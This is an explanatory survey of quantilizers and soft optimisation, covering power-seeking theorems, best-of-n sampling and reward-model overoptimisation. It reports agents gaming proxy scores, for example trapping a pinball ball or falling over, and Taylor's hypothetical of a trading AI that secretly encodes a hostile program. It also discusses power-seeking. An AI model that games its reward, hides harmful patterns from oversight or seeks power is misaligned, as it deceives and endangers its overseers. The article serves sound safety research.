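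The theorem extends this count to larger sets of options. For any q, if one group of options contains n copies of another (roughly, n matching sets of outcomes), then at least n times as many score assignments make a quantilizer favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for maximisers, satisficers and agents that seek the lowest score, so limiting optimisation does not remove the tendency to favour larger groups, which comes from the number of options.

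The proof for quantilizers assumes that γ gives every option the same probability, so an imitator would also survive two thirds of the time in the Pac-Man example. People's habits are rarely that even, and if γ gave death a probability of 98 per cent and each fruit 1 per cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would die at least 96 per cent of the time, whatever the scores. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result also holds for uneven base distributions if every option in the larger group is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one.

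The theorem is therefore consistent with MIRI's hope that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize control of resources if such plans were very unlikely under γ. But people routinely save money, make allies and try to keep their jobs. These milder ways of gaining power are common under γ, so a quantilizer can adopt them freely.

People also disagree about how much such theorems reveal about real AI systems. David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that they do not establish a tendency strong enough to support the case that power-seeking AI is a significant existential risk. One reason for caution is that the quantilizer theorem counts every reassignment of the scores equally, whereas designers choose scores for a purpose.

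### Too much selection or too little

Even with a good base distribution, a designer can choose the wrong q. Armstrong described a situation that suits quantilizers, in which most actions have modest scores and little hidden harm, a smaller number score better and are still fairly safe, and a very few score highest and do great harm. The quantilizer should keep enough of the good, safe actions to outweigh the harmful ones.

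Suppose that 900 of the thousand plans are ordinary, with a score of 50 and no hidden cost. Another 90 are good plans with a score of 80, and the last ten have a score of 100 but a hidden cost of 200. The middle column below gives the average true value for several choices of q. In the right-hand column, the 90 good plans also have a hidden cost of 200:

| q | Good plans are safe | Good plans are harmful too |
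|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 33.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 62 | −118 |
| 0.02 | −10 | −110 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −100 |

If the good plans are safe, q = 0.5 is too large, because the agent still mostly picks ordinary plans. At q = 0.01 it picks only harmful ones. A value of 0.1 works well, but the agent cannot discover this from the scores.

If the good plans are harmful too, every q below 1 gives a worse result than imitation. Armstrong concluded that in such cases the designers had chosen a terrible score. They need a better one before they can benefit from a quantilizer.

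Armstrong also considered an agent that picks at random among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. This is less likely to let in mediocre actions but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the example, the agent would choose among the 100 best plans if it accepted scores within 20 per cent of the maximum, but among only the ten harmful ones if it accepted those within 10 per cent. The rule also removes the probability cap. If a fault gave one plan a score of a million, no other plan would score within the accepted range, and the agent would pick that one every time.

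The rule makes more sense if the designers know the maximum score and can arrange for a safe plan to come close to it. Armstrong imagined an AI system whose only goal is to make one paperclip, with a score that cannot rise above one. The designers leave steel, simple tools for melting and stretching it, and some mechanical arms within its reach. They are confident that they could make a paperclip with this equipment, so at least one safe plan should score well, and there are probably many similar ones. This relies on people's predictions of what will work, which can also be wrong.

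### Setting q from the size of the error

If there are no hidden benefits, the designer can choose q by weighing the gain in score against the possible loss, k/q. The gain depends on how common the better plans are under γ. Suppose a fifth of the plans drawn from γ score 90, the rest score 50, and k = 2. An imitator has an average score of 58 and guarantees 56. With q = 0.2, the agent picks only plans that score 90, loses at most 10 and guarantees 80. Lowering q to 0.1 cannot raise the score further, but it doubles the possible loss and cuts the guarantee to 70.

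If only 2 per cent of plans score 90, the imitator guarantees 48.8. Picking only the best plans would require q = 0.02, which allows a loss of 100 and gives a guarantee of −10. Intermediate values of q are also worse than imitation. In this kind of example, selection improves the guarantee only if the share of better plans, multiplied by their advantage in score, exceeds k. That product was 0.2 × 40 = 8 in the earlier example and is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 here. A quantilizer is thus best at making people's occasional good work routine, and its guarantee gives little support for pursuing very rare successes.

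The designer still has to find k. Gillen proposed taking it from a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a trained model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training examples. The designer would train a model on examples that people had labelled to estimate the value of plans, then test it on labelled examples held back from training and calculate the bound statistically from the results. The better the model did on this test, the more strongly the agent could select.

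Ruling out rare errors takes many checks. A model that is wrong about 1 per cent of plans still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks. If a single mistake could have a cost of 1,000, the designers would have to allow for a k of 10 even after the model passed all 300. To bring k down to 1 with the same confidence, they would need it to pass about 3,000.

Researchers can also derive generalisation bounds from theory, without a separate test, but these may be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16 per cent on the error rate of a model that recognises handwritten digits, when the true rate is estimated at 1.8 per cent. With evenly spread scores, a ninefold overestimate of k makes the recommended q three times as large. If k were really 1, the designers would choose a q of 0.42 instead of 0.14 and could guarantee only about 58 instead of 86.

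Gillen's own version uses more information than a single k. The model gives a range of possible values for each plan, with a probability for each value, and the bound limits how little probability the model gives to the correct values on average. The agent then considers every set of true values that the bound allows and chooses the strategy with the best worst case. If the bound only limits the average distance between estimated and true value, as Taylor's does, this strategy is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's bound, the agent may do better to skip the very highest-ranked plans if the model's estimates for them are too uncertain. In toy examples, selection ranged from the equivalent of q = 0.63 to q = 0.02, and was stronger when the information about value was better.

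Such a bound gives little information about situations that never occur in the training distribution, and people can label only outcomes they can judge. The bound also measures agreement with the labels, so a mistake that all the labellers share does not count as an error. Gillen expected that designers would need very high certainty about value before the rule allowed strong selection, and that they would be tempted to bypass the rule.

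### Carey's tests

Carey tested quantilizers on three video games and simulations, each with a proxy score that an agent could exploit:

| Task | Proxy score | True value | What the maximising agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finishing line | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one point for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
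| Hopper: make a simulated robot move forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before the attempt ends plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

The proxy for Hopper had some basis, because leaning forward was correlated with better performance when people controlled the robot. The correlation no longer held once an agent tried to lean as far as possible.

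For the base distribution, Carey used recordings of people playing: 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car attempts by hand, Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper attempts in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing collection. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole attempts by their total proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate the players' moves in those attempts. Carey tried q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs from different random starting points, and compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy score.

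In all three tasks, the maximising agent got a high proxy score but a low true value. The quantilizers did better, although theory did not guarantee that they would.

The comparison with imitation was much less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, copying people was enough to avoid the maximiser's failure, and selecting the best-scoring attempts made the results somewhat worse. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" holds against the maximising agents in all three tasks, but clearly holds against imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01.

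The results also ran against the theory. Only Video Pinball met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because the part missing from its score was a penalty and could never be positive, yet the clear success came in Hopper. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not even clearly raise the proxy score, so the networks were apparently failing to reproduce what made the best games score well. This may be partly because there were too few examples. The top 1 per cent of the recordings amounted to about 38 attempts in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and about four games in Video Pinball.

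## Decisions made in sequence

Carey's quantilizers ranked complete attempts at a game. An agent could instead quantilize each move separately. This usually earns a higher score, but it can weaken the guarantee enormously, because the small departures from the base distribution at each move multiply.

Taylor showed this with two independent games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1, which is its score, and γ makes all numbers equally likely. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Drawing both numbers from γ does so with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. If the hidden harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, the agent causes it every time, 64 times as often as γ would.

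An agent that quantilizes over both games together ranks pairs of numbers by their total. The top eighth consists of the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The harmful pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs and all fall in this top eighth, so the agent draws one with probability (1/64)/(1/8) = 1/8, only eight times the base rate.

| Agent | Average total score | Chance of harm | Multiple of the base level |
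|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Quantilizes the pair | 1.67 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Quantilizes each game | 1.88 | 1 | 64 |

An agent that quantilizes each of T independent steps can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under γ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that limit is ten billion. Even with q = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth of the options at each step, the limit is about 38,000 over 100 steps.

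### When costs add up

The multiplication does damage only if the harm depends on a combination of steps. Suppose instead that the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of a separate, non-negative cost for each step:

c(a₁, …, a_T) = c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T)

The single-choice bound applies to each step, so the agent's expected cost at that step is at most 1/q times γ's. Adding up the steps gives

expected total cost under the agent ≤ (1/q) × expected total cost under γ.

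The factor is 1/q regardless of the number of steps. If each number above 0.875 in the two games has a cost of 1, a draw from γ has an expected cost of 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. The agent that quantilizes each game has a cost of 2, which is eight times as much.

Taylor warned that it may be dangerous to assume that the costs of successive decisions are additive, and gave an example in which an AI system buys or sells one Google share every minute. Under γ, it does each with a probability of 50 per cent. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, it runs the resulting file as a program. The system could choose when to buy and when to sell so that the file contains the code of a hostile AI.

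No single trade does any harm, and γ would make each one half the time. If the total hidden harm is the sum of the harm from each trade, the system can do at most twice as much as γ. But together the trades encode a file that γ would produce with a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000, and the system produces it every time.

Taylor did not think that quantilizing each trade independently would lead an agent to spell out a program. An agent that ranks each trade by its immediate profit has no reason to do so. But if running the program would raise the agent's final score, and the agent ranked each trade by its expected effect on that score, q = 0.5 would let it choose the right digit every minute.

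Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption about costs could permit independent quantilizing and still rule out the hostile program. A partial answer is to assume a limit on how many steps can interact to cause harm. If the steps are independent and each source of harm involves at most two of them, the bound is (1/q)², however long the sequence is. The designers would need to know that no harmful pattern involved more than two steps.

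### The price of choosing whole plans

Designers who know nothing about how costs combine can treat the whole run as a single choice of policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The agent ranks policies by expected total score, draws one from the top fraction q and follows it throughout, which is how Carey's theory treats tasks with many steps. The 1/q bound then covers everything the agent does in the run, including harmful patterns of actions.

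However, all the steps have to share that single factor of 1/q. Suppose that a plan consists of independent steps, and that under γ the score of each step is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. With q = 0.1, the results are:

| Steps in the plan | Average score per step, choosing whole plans | Average score per step, choosing step by step | Largest multiple of γ's probability, choosing step by step |
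|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 95 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 55 | 95 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 95 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |

An imitator would average 50. In a long plan, good and bad steps tend to cancel out, so even the best tenth of plans consist mostly of ordinary steps. Making the plan a hundred times longer cuts the gain per step to about a tenth of what it was.

A smaller q is a poor remedy. Three in ten single steps score at least 70, but fewer than one in a trillion 100-step plans average that much. To average 70 by choosing whole plans, the agent would need a q about that small, which would make the bound useless. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a similar model, in which an agent draws several candidates and favours those with high scores. In that model, choosing among whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer, and choosing each element separately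 performs much better.

Engineers can compromise by choosing in blocks. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), a language model writes several possible continuations of a fixed length, a scoring model picks the most promising, and the process repeats from there. This earned as much reward as choosing among complete answers, with up to ten times fewer candidates. But keeping the best of four continuations can make a continuation up to four times as likely, so after ten blocks a complete answer may be 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it would be without selection.

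### Quantilal control

In most tasks, early actions affect which situations arise later. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a version of quantilization for this setting in two essays, the later being *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018). Kosoy replaces the unknown cost of a plan with an unknown penalty for each state. The hidden cost of a run is the average penalty over the states the agent passes through, usually with less weight on later ones. A trusted reference policy, such as a person's usual way of doing the task, replaces γ. The agent knows that the penalties are never negative and average at most k under the reference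 policy.

Let Z(s) be the share of the time that the agent spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the share that the reference policy spends there, with the same weighting. As in the single-choice game, an adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty on one state, the one where Z(s)/Z₀(s) is largest. The agent's guarantee is therefore

average score − k × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

A policy that makes this guarantee as high as possible is called quantilal.

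Suppose a delivery robot takes one of three routes each hour. The main road scores 50, an alley scores 80 and a path along a railway line scores 100. After using the alley or the railway, the robot must spend an hour on the main road to recharge. If k = 1 and the weighting is nearly even over a long run, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Main road | Alley | Railway | Average score | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
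|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89% | 10% | 1% | 53.5 | 1 | 52.5 |
| Maximising | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Quantilal | 50% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 65.9 | 4.5 | 61.4 |

The quantilal policy leaves the main road whenever it can, and then takes the alley ten times as often as the railway, as the reference policy does. If the robot didn't need to recharge, it could avoid the main road altogether, and its best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.11 applied to the reference policy's hours. In general, an agent's available actions limit how it can divide its time, so a quantilal policy need not amount to drawing from a top fraction of anything.

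Quantilal policies share several properties with ordinary optimal policies. The agent can always choose one that depends only on the time and the current state, because the guarantee depends only on how much time the agent spends in each state, and a policy without memory of earlier states can reproduce any such division of time. If the weight on each later step shrinks by a constant factor, the agent can also use the same rule at every step. The guarantee changes continuously with the scores, the probabilities and k, and it approaches a fixed value as the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future.

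Quantilal policies differ from optimal policies in two ways. An optimal policy can always be deterministic, but a quantilal policy may have to randomise, as the robot does between the alley and the railway. A quantilal policy can also depend on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects which penalties are possible.

There are too many policies to search one by one. An environment with 100 states and five actions in each has about 10⁷⁰ policies that assign one fixed action to every state. Everitt and colleagues considered their general quantilising agent for multi-step environments impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

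Kosoy avoids the search with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns, 501 in this example, are the guarantee and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, be consistent with how the world moves between states, and be zero in any state that the reference policy never visits. For every other state s, the guarantee must be at or below the average score minus k × Z(s)/Z₀(s). Dividing the share of time for each action in a state by the total share for that state then gives the probability of choosing that action there.

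Kosoy's first algorithm computes the value of the best guarantee exactly and finds a policy that comes within any chosen margin of it. Kosoy's later essay shows that a single linear program gives an exact quantilal policy. Both methods run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description, so by this measure quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

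But the description must list every state and probability, and the agent must know them in advance. The method also assumes that penalties add up from state to state. It can handle Taylor's trading example only if the state includes the whole record of past trades. The reference policy would then almost never reach the fatal file, so the agent could hardly ever reach it either. But the number of states would double with every trade, so no computer could list them all.

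*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a worst case without listing all the states. The algorithm collects runs from a reference policy, estimates how much the current policy's state visits differ from the reference policy's, and uses reinforcement learning to improve a worst-case objective. It measures the difference by χ² divergence, which takes the ratio of the two policies' visits, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the reference policy's visits. For rare states, a limit on this divergence is looser than a cap on the ratio. Under a χ² limit of 1, a state that the reference policy meets once in a million steps can become as common as once in a thousand, whereas a cap with q = 0.1 would allow it only once in 100,000.

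### Imitating the best runs

An agent can choose among complete plans without writing them down. Like Carey's quantilizers, it can learn by imitating only the successful runs in a set of recordings. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this method, which language model developers use widely. In each state, the new policy takes each action as often as the successful runs did.

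Suppose a new policy multiplies the probability of each action by the factor by which that action raises the chance of success. If the agent's actions fully determine what happens, this reproduces whole-plan quantilizing exactly, with q equal to the original success rate. For example, if a tenth of runs originally succeed and an opening move raises the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, the new policy chooses that move twice as often. The next move raises the chance to 50 per cent and becomes 2.5 times as likely, and the last makes success certain and becomes twice as likely. The whole run is therefore 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10 times as likely as before, which is 1/q. Text generation meets the condition because each new word is added to the ones before it.

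The limit can fail when chance plays a part. Suppose the first two moves raise the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, and bad luck then sends it back to 10. The policy has already made that pair of moves five times as likely, and it can make the moves that take the agent from 10 per cent to certain success another ten times as likely. The whole run may then be 50 times as likely as before, because the policy imitates the moves in successful runs but cannot reproduce their luck.

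Russo proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate, even when chance plays a part, but the improvement may be tiny. In one example, an agent picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. After imitating its successful runs, it picks the better option 50.5 per cent of the time, and its overall success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Always picking the better option would raise the rate to 50.5 per cent, a gain a hundred times as large.

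The promise of no harm fails if success means exceeding a score threshold instead of achieving the real goal. Russo gives an example with 100 options that score between 0 and 1. One reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. The reliable option beats 0.9 about 58 per cent of the time, and a typical volatile one does so 20 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes about 1.5 per cent of the time and a typical volatile one about 6 per cent. Imitating the runs that pass this stricter threshold can therefore lower the average score. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this problem by ranking policies on their expected scores, so a lucky result does not move a policy up the ranking.

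Benjamin Kolb's project proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, describes how reinforcement learning might approximate a quantilizer over whole runs. The agent would learn, for each action, the chance of finishing above a chosen total score. It would have to remember its score so far, because an agent that needs 20 more points should act differently from one that needs 200. In a random environment, the method could make the agent seek risks in some situations and avoid them in others. Kolb planned to test the method on games with deliberately faulty scores and on small language models.

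## Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Nobody can list and rank every essay, computer program or business plan an agent might produce. An agent can still quantilize if it has a model that produces each action about as often as γ does, such as a language model trained to imitate careful people. It draws N candidates from the model, scores them, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

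The candidates differ between runs, but this method satisfies the probability cap exactly. An action a appears among the candidates Nγ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the agent's choice. The agent therefore chooses a with probability at most γ(a)/q.

Engineers usually prefer a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring of n candidates. For example, a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top-scoring answer.

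### The best-of-n distribution

Let F(a) be the score percentile of action a, which is the probability that a draw from γ scores lower than a, and assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. For the agent to choose a, one of the n draws must produce a and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

P(a) = n × F(a)^(n−1) × γ(a)

Since F(a) is at most 1, the ratio of P(a) to γ(a) never exceeds n. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of γ. The cap also holds when scores tie, because the agent can only choose an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a at least once in n tries is at most nγ(a).

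Suppose the two highest-scoring of the thousand equally likely plans from earlier each have a hidden cost of 500. Best-of-100 draws at least one of them 18 per cent of the time, so its expected hidden cost is about 91. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected hidden cost of 100.

The two methods also differ in their KL divergence from γ, which is the average of log(P(a)/γ(a)) over the agent's choices, using natural logarithms. For a quantilizer, the ratio is 1/q for every action above the cut-off, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). Under best-of-n, the logarithm of the winner's percentile averages −1/n, which gives

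KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Agent | Largest ratio to γ | Average percentile of the choice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0.990 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-199 | 199 | 0.995 | 4.3 |

Best-of-100 selects less strictly than the quantilizer because all 100 draws miss the top 1 per cent of γ about 37 per cent of the time. Matching the quantilizer's average percentile takes 199 draws, which nearly doubles the cap. However, best-of-199 has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer, almost exactly the lowest possible for that average percentile. A designer who wants protection against unknown hidden costs should care about the cap, and the quantilizer is better by that standard.

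*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which the agent also draws the number of candidates at random, from a Poisson distribution. When scores are evenly spread, the variant's KL divergence stays within 0.007 of the lowest possible at every setting.

### When sampling is too slow

An agent needs about 1/q candidates to find one in the top fraction q. For q = 0.1 that is only ten, but for q = 0.000001 the agent must generate and score a million candidates for each decision. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-60,000 reaches about 10 nats, and reaching 20 would take 1.3 billion candidates.

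Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in reply to Taylor. He was considering an agent that searches for good actions, as a trained neural network might, instead of relying on samples from γ. It is hard to train a network to satisfy Taylor's guarantee, which covers every possible cost function, including ones that nobody could compute. Christiano suggested guarding only against cost functions that a model can learn, by training the agent alongside an adversary that looks for a cost function on which the agent does badly.

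The adversary can do this by betting. It sees equal numbers of unlabelled actions from the agent and from γ, and may bet that an action came from the agent. A correct bet wins the stake, and a wrong one loses 1/q times the stake. If the adversary stakes c(a) on each action a, it makes no profit on average exactly when the agent's expected cost under c is at most 1/q times γ's. Training rewards the agent for high scores and penalises it for any profit the adversary makes.

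For example, let q = 0.01, and suppose one in a million of a careful trader's trades causes a crash, compared with one in a thousand of the agent's. Over a million trades from each source, an adversary that stakes 1 on every crash-causing trade wins 1,000 on the agent's trades and loses 100 on the trader's. The agent can stop the adversary from profiting only by making crash-causing trades less often.

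This requires an adversary that can recognise when a trade will cause a crash. The adversary would fail on Taylor's example of share trades that spell out a hostile program if it could not tell the resulting file from a random one. Training might also miss a profitable bet. The guarantee is therefore weaker than a true quantilizer's, but the agent no longer needs 1/q candidates for each decision.

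### When more samples start to hurt

The cap limits how much harm best-of-n can do, but it does not guarantee that increasing n helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true value changes as n grows. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human evaluator with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, written by a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which provided the proxy scores for best-of-n.

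True value first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true value closely followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd)

where α measures the early benefit of selection and β the damage from overdoing it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at best-of-54, for instance, the whole gain would be gone at about best-of-440,000. The researchers chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict those up to 60,000 well.

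Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before results got worse. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall but at much higher KL divergence, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. The experiment treats the large reward model as infallible. Any mistakes that model makes about what people want would add to those Gao and colleagues measured.

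Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this kind of decline can happen. They write ε for the square root of the proxy score's average squared error under γ. Best-of-n chooses each action at most n times as often as γ does, so the average squared error among its choices is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 for best-of-4 but could be 0.5 for best-of-100. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n loses about as much as the bound allows. But a larger n also makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, so the best n balances this benefit against the larger possible error.

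A made-up example shows how the peak arises. Let true value equal the score percentile up to 0.95 and be zero above it, so that the top 5 per cent of actions are worthless:

| Cap on the ratio to γ | Average true value, best-of-n | Average true value, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-n under moderate selection, because it never picks from the bottom of the ranking. Under stricter selection it can pick only worthless actions, while best-of-20 still avoids them 36 per cent of the time.

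Khalaf and colleagues proved that true value changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Which of these happens depends on the highest scores that good and bad answers can get. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that the scores of right answers follow one bell curve and those of wrong answers another. If right answers score higher on average, a second candidate helps. But if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the highest of a very large number of candidates will almost certainly be wrong. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

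n* = exp( (difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, n* is about 260, and if they differ by 0.2, it is about 270,000. An engineer who slightly misjudges the spread of the scores may therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how many candidates are safe.

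Another question is how far an agent can optimise against a proxy trained on a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simple model in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the designers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question, and the KL divergence from γ is at most K, then

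gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons and no faster.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true value. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. The highest true value that each proxy could reach grew in line with the square root of log M. More data therefore helps very slowly, since the square root of log M is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with log M fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly.

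### Correcting for too much selection

The most direct remedy is to stop increasing n when the average true value stops rising. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that point from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. They also tune a softer form of best-of-n, in which candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, but the highest is not always chosen. In one test, a small language model called Pythia wrote 60,000 answers to a prompt, and they made true value fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, the tuned soft version had about 10 per cent more true value than ordinary best-of-n.

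In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning kept the agent near the peak in cases where true value rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it and follow the base distribution.

Tuning needs some true values, which may be hard to get or unavailable. Yano and colleagues try to do without them by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher average belongs to the right answers. The agent can then estimate n* and stop early. But if the evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average, the two groups will be labelled the wrong way round.

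Huang and colleagues change the selection rule so that drawing more candidates does not mean selecting more strictly. Their agent aims to choose each action with probability

P(a) = γ(a) × max(0, (S(a) − λ)/β)

Here β sets how cautious the agent is, and λ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the cut-off, the ratio of the agent's probability to γ's rises linearly with the score, whereas a quantilizer's ratio jumps to 1/q. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a largest ratio of 100, the agent chooses from the top 2 per cent. The largest ratio depends on β and the range of the scores, so extra candidates only help the agent follow the rule more accurately. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001, this method can come within about 0.001 of the best achievable true value in cases where even a perfectly tuned best-of-n falls short by 0.01.

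In the experiments, the correction helped mainly when the reward model was poor. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini answered school maths problems from GSM8K. With the weakest of four reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave an accuracy 5.6 per cent lower than taking a single answer, while the corrected method, with β tuned, gave one 0.9 per cent higher. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent, and ordinary best-of-n was slightly ahead.

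Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this correction is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They instead lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer becomes a penalty, which they call caution. They trained the network on GSM8K only and tested it on three sets of problems, with Llama-3.2-3B writing the answers. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512:

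| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three sets, but on the last two the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. Caution changes which answers rank highest but leaves the probability cap at n, and a harmful answer that looks familiar can still be selected.

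Limiting selection can make the chosen answers less safe if the score happens to favour harmless ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) used 714 prompts intended to draw harmful answers from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One model filtered out answers it judged unsafe, a reward model ranked the rest, and a separate classifier determined which of the chosen answers were unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1 per cent at n = 1 to 13.4 per cent at n = 256. With another reward model ranking the same answers, it fell to 6.8 per cent. A version of Huang and colleagues' rule gave 8.7 per cent with this second reward model, because it relied less on a ranking that favoured safe answers.

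### Language models as base distributions

The strength of the guarantees depends on the base distribution, here the language model that supplies the candidates. In Wachi and colleagues' test, 9.1 per cent of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe before any selection. At that rate, the cap gives no protection once n reaches 11.

A pretrained language model predicts how a text will continue. Its training data includes thrillers, propaganda and fraudulent emails as well as the work of careful people, and what it imitates depends on the prompt. If the prompt describes a daring plan to save a company, the model may continue it as a novelist would.

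Engineers can bring the model closer to a careful person by fine-tuning it on human demonstrations, as Gao and colleagues did. They compared answer-writing models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers before selection and gained less from it, but the true value of its answers peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They suggest that a larger model may be better at imitating the demonstrators. If that is right, larger models make better base distributions without making a given amount of selection more dangerous, though two sizes are not much evidence.

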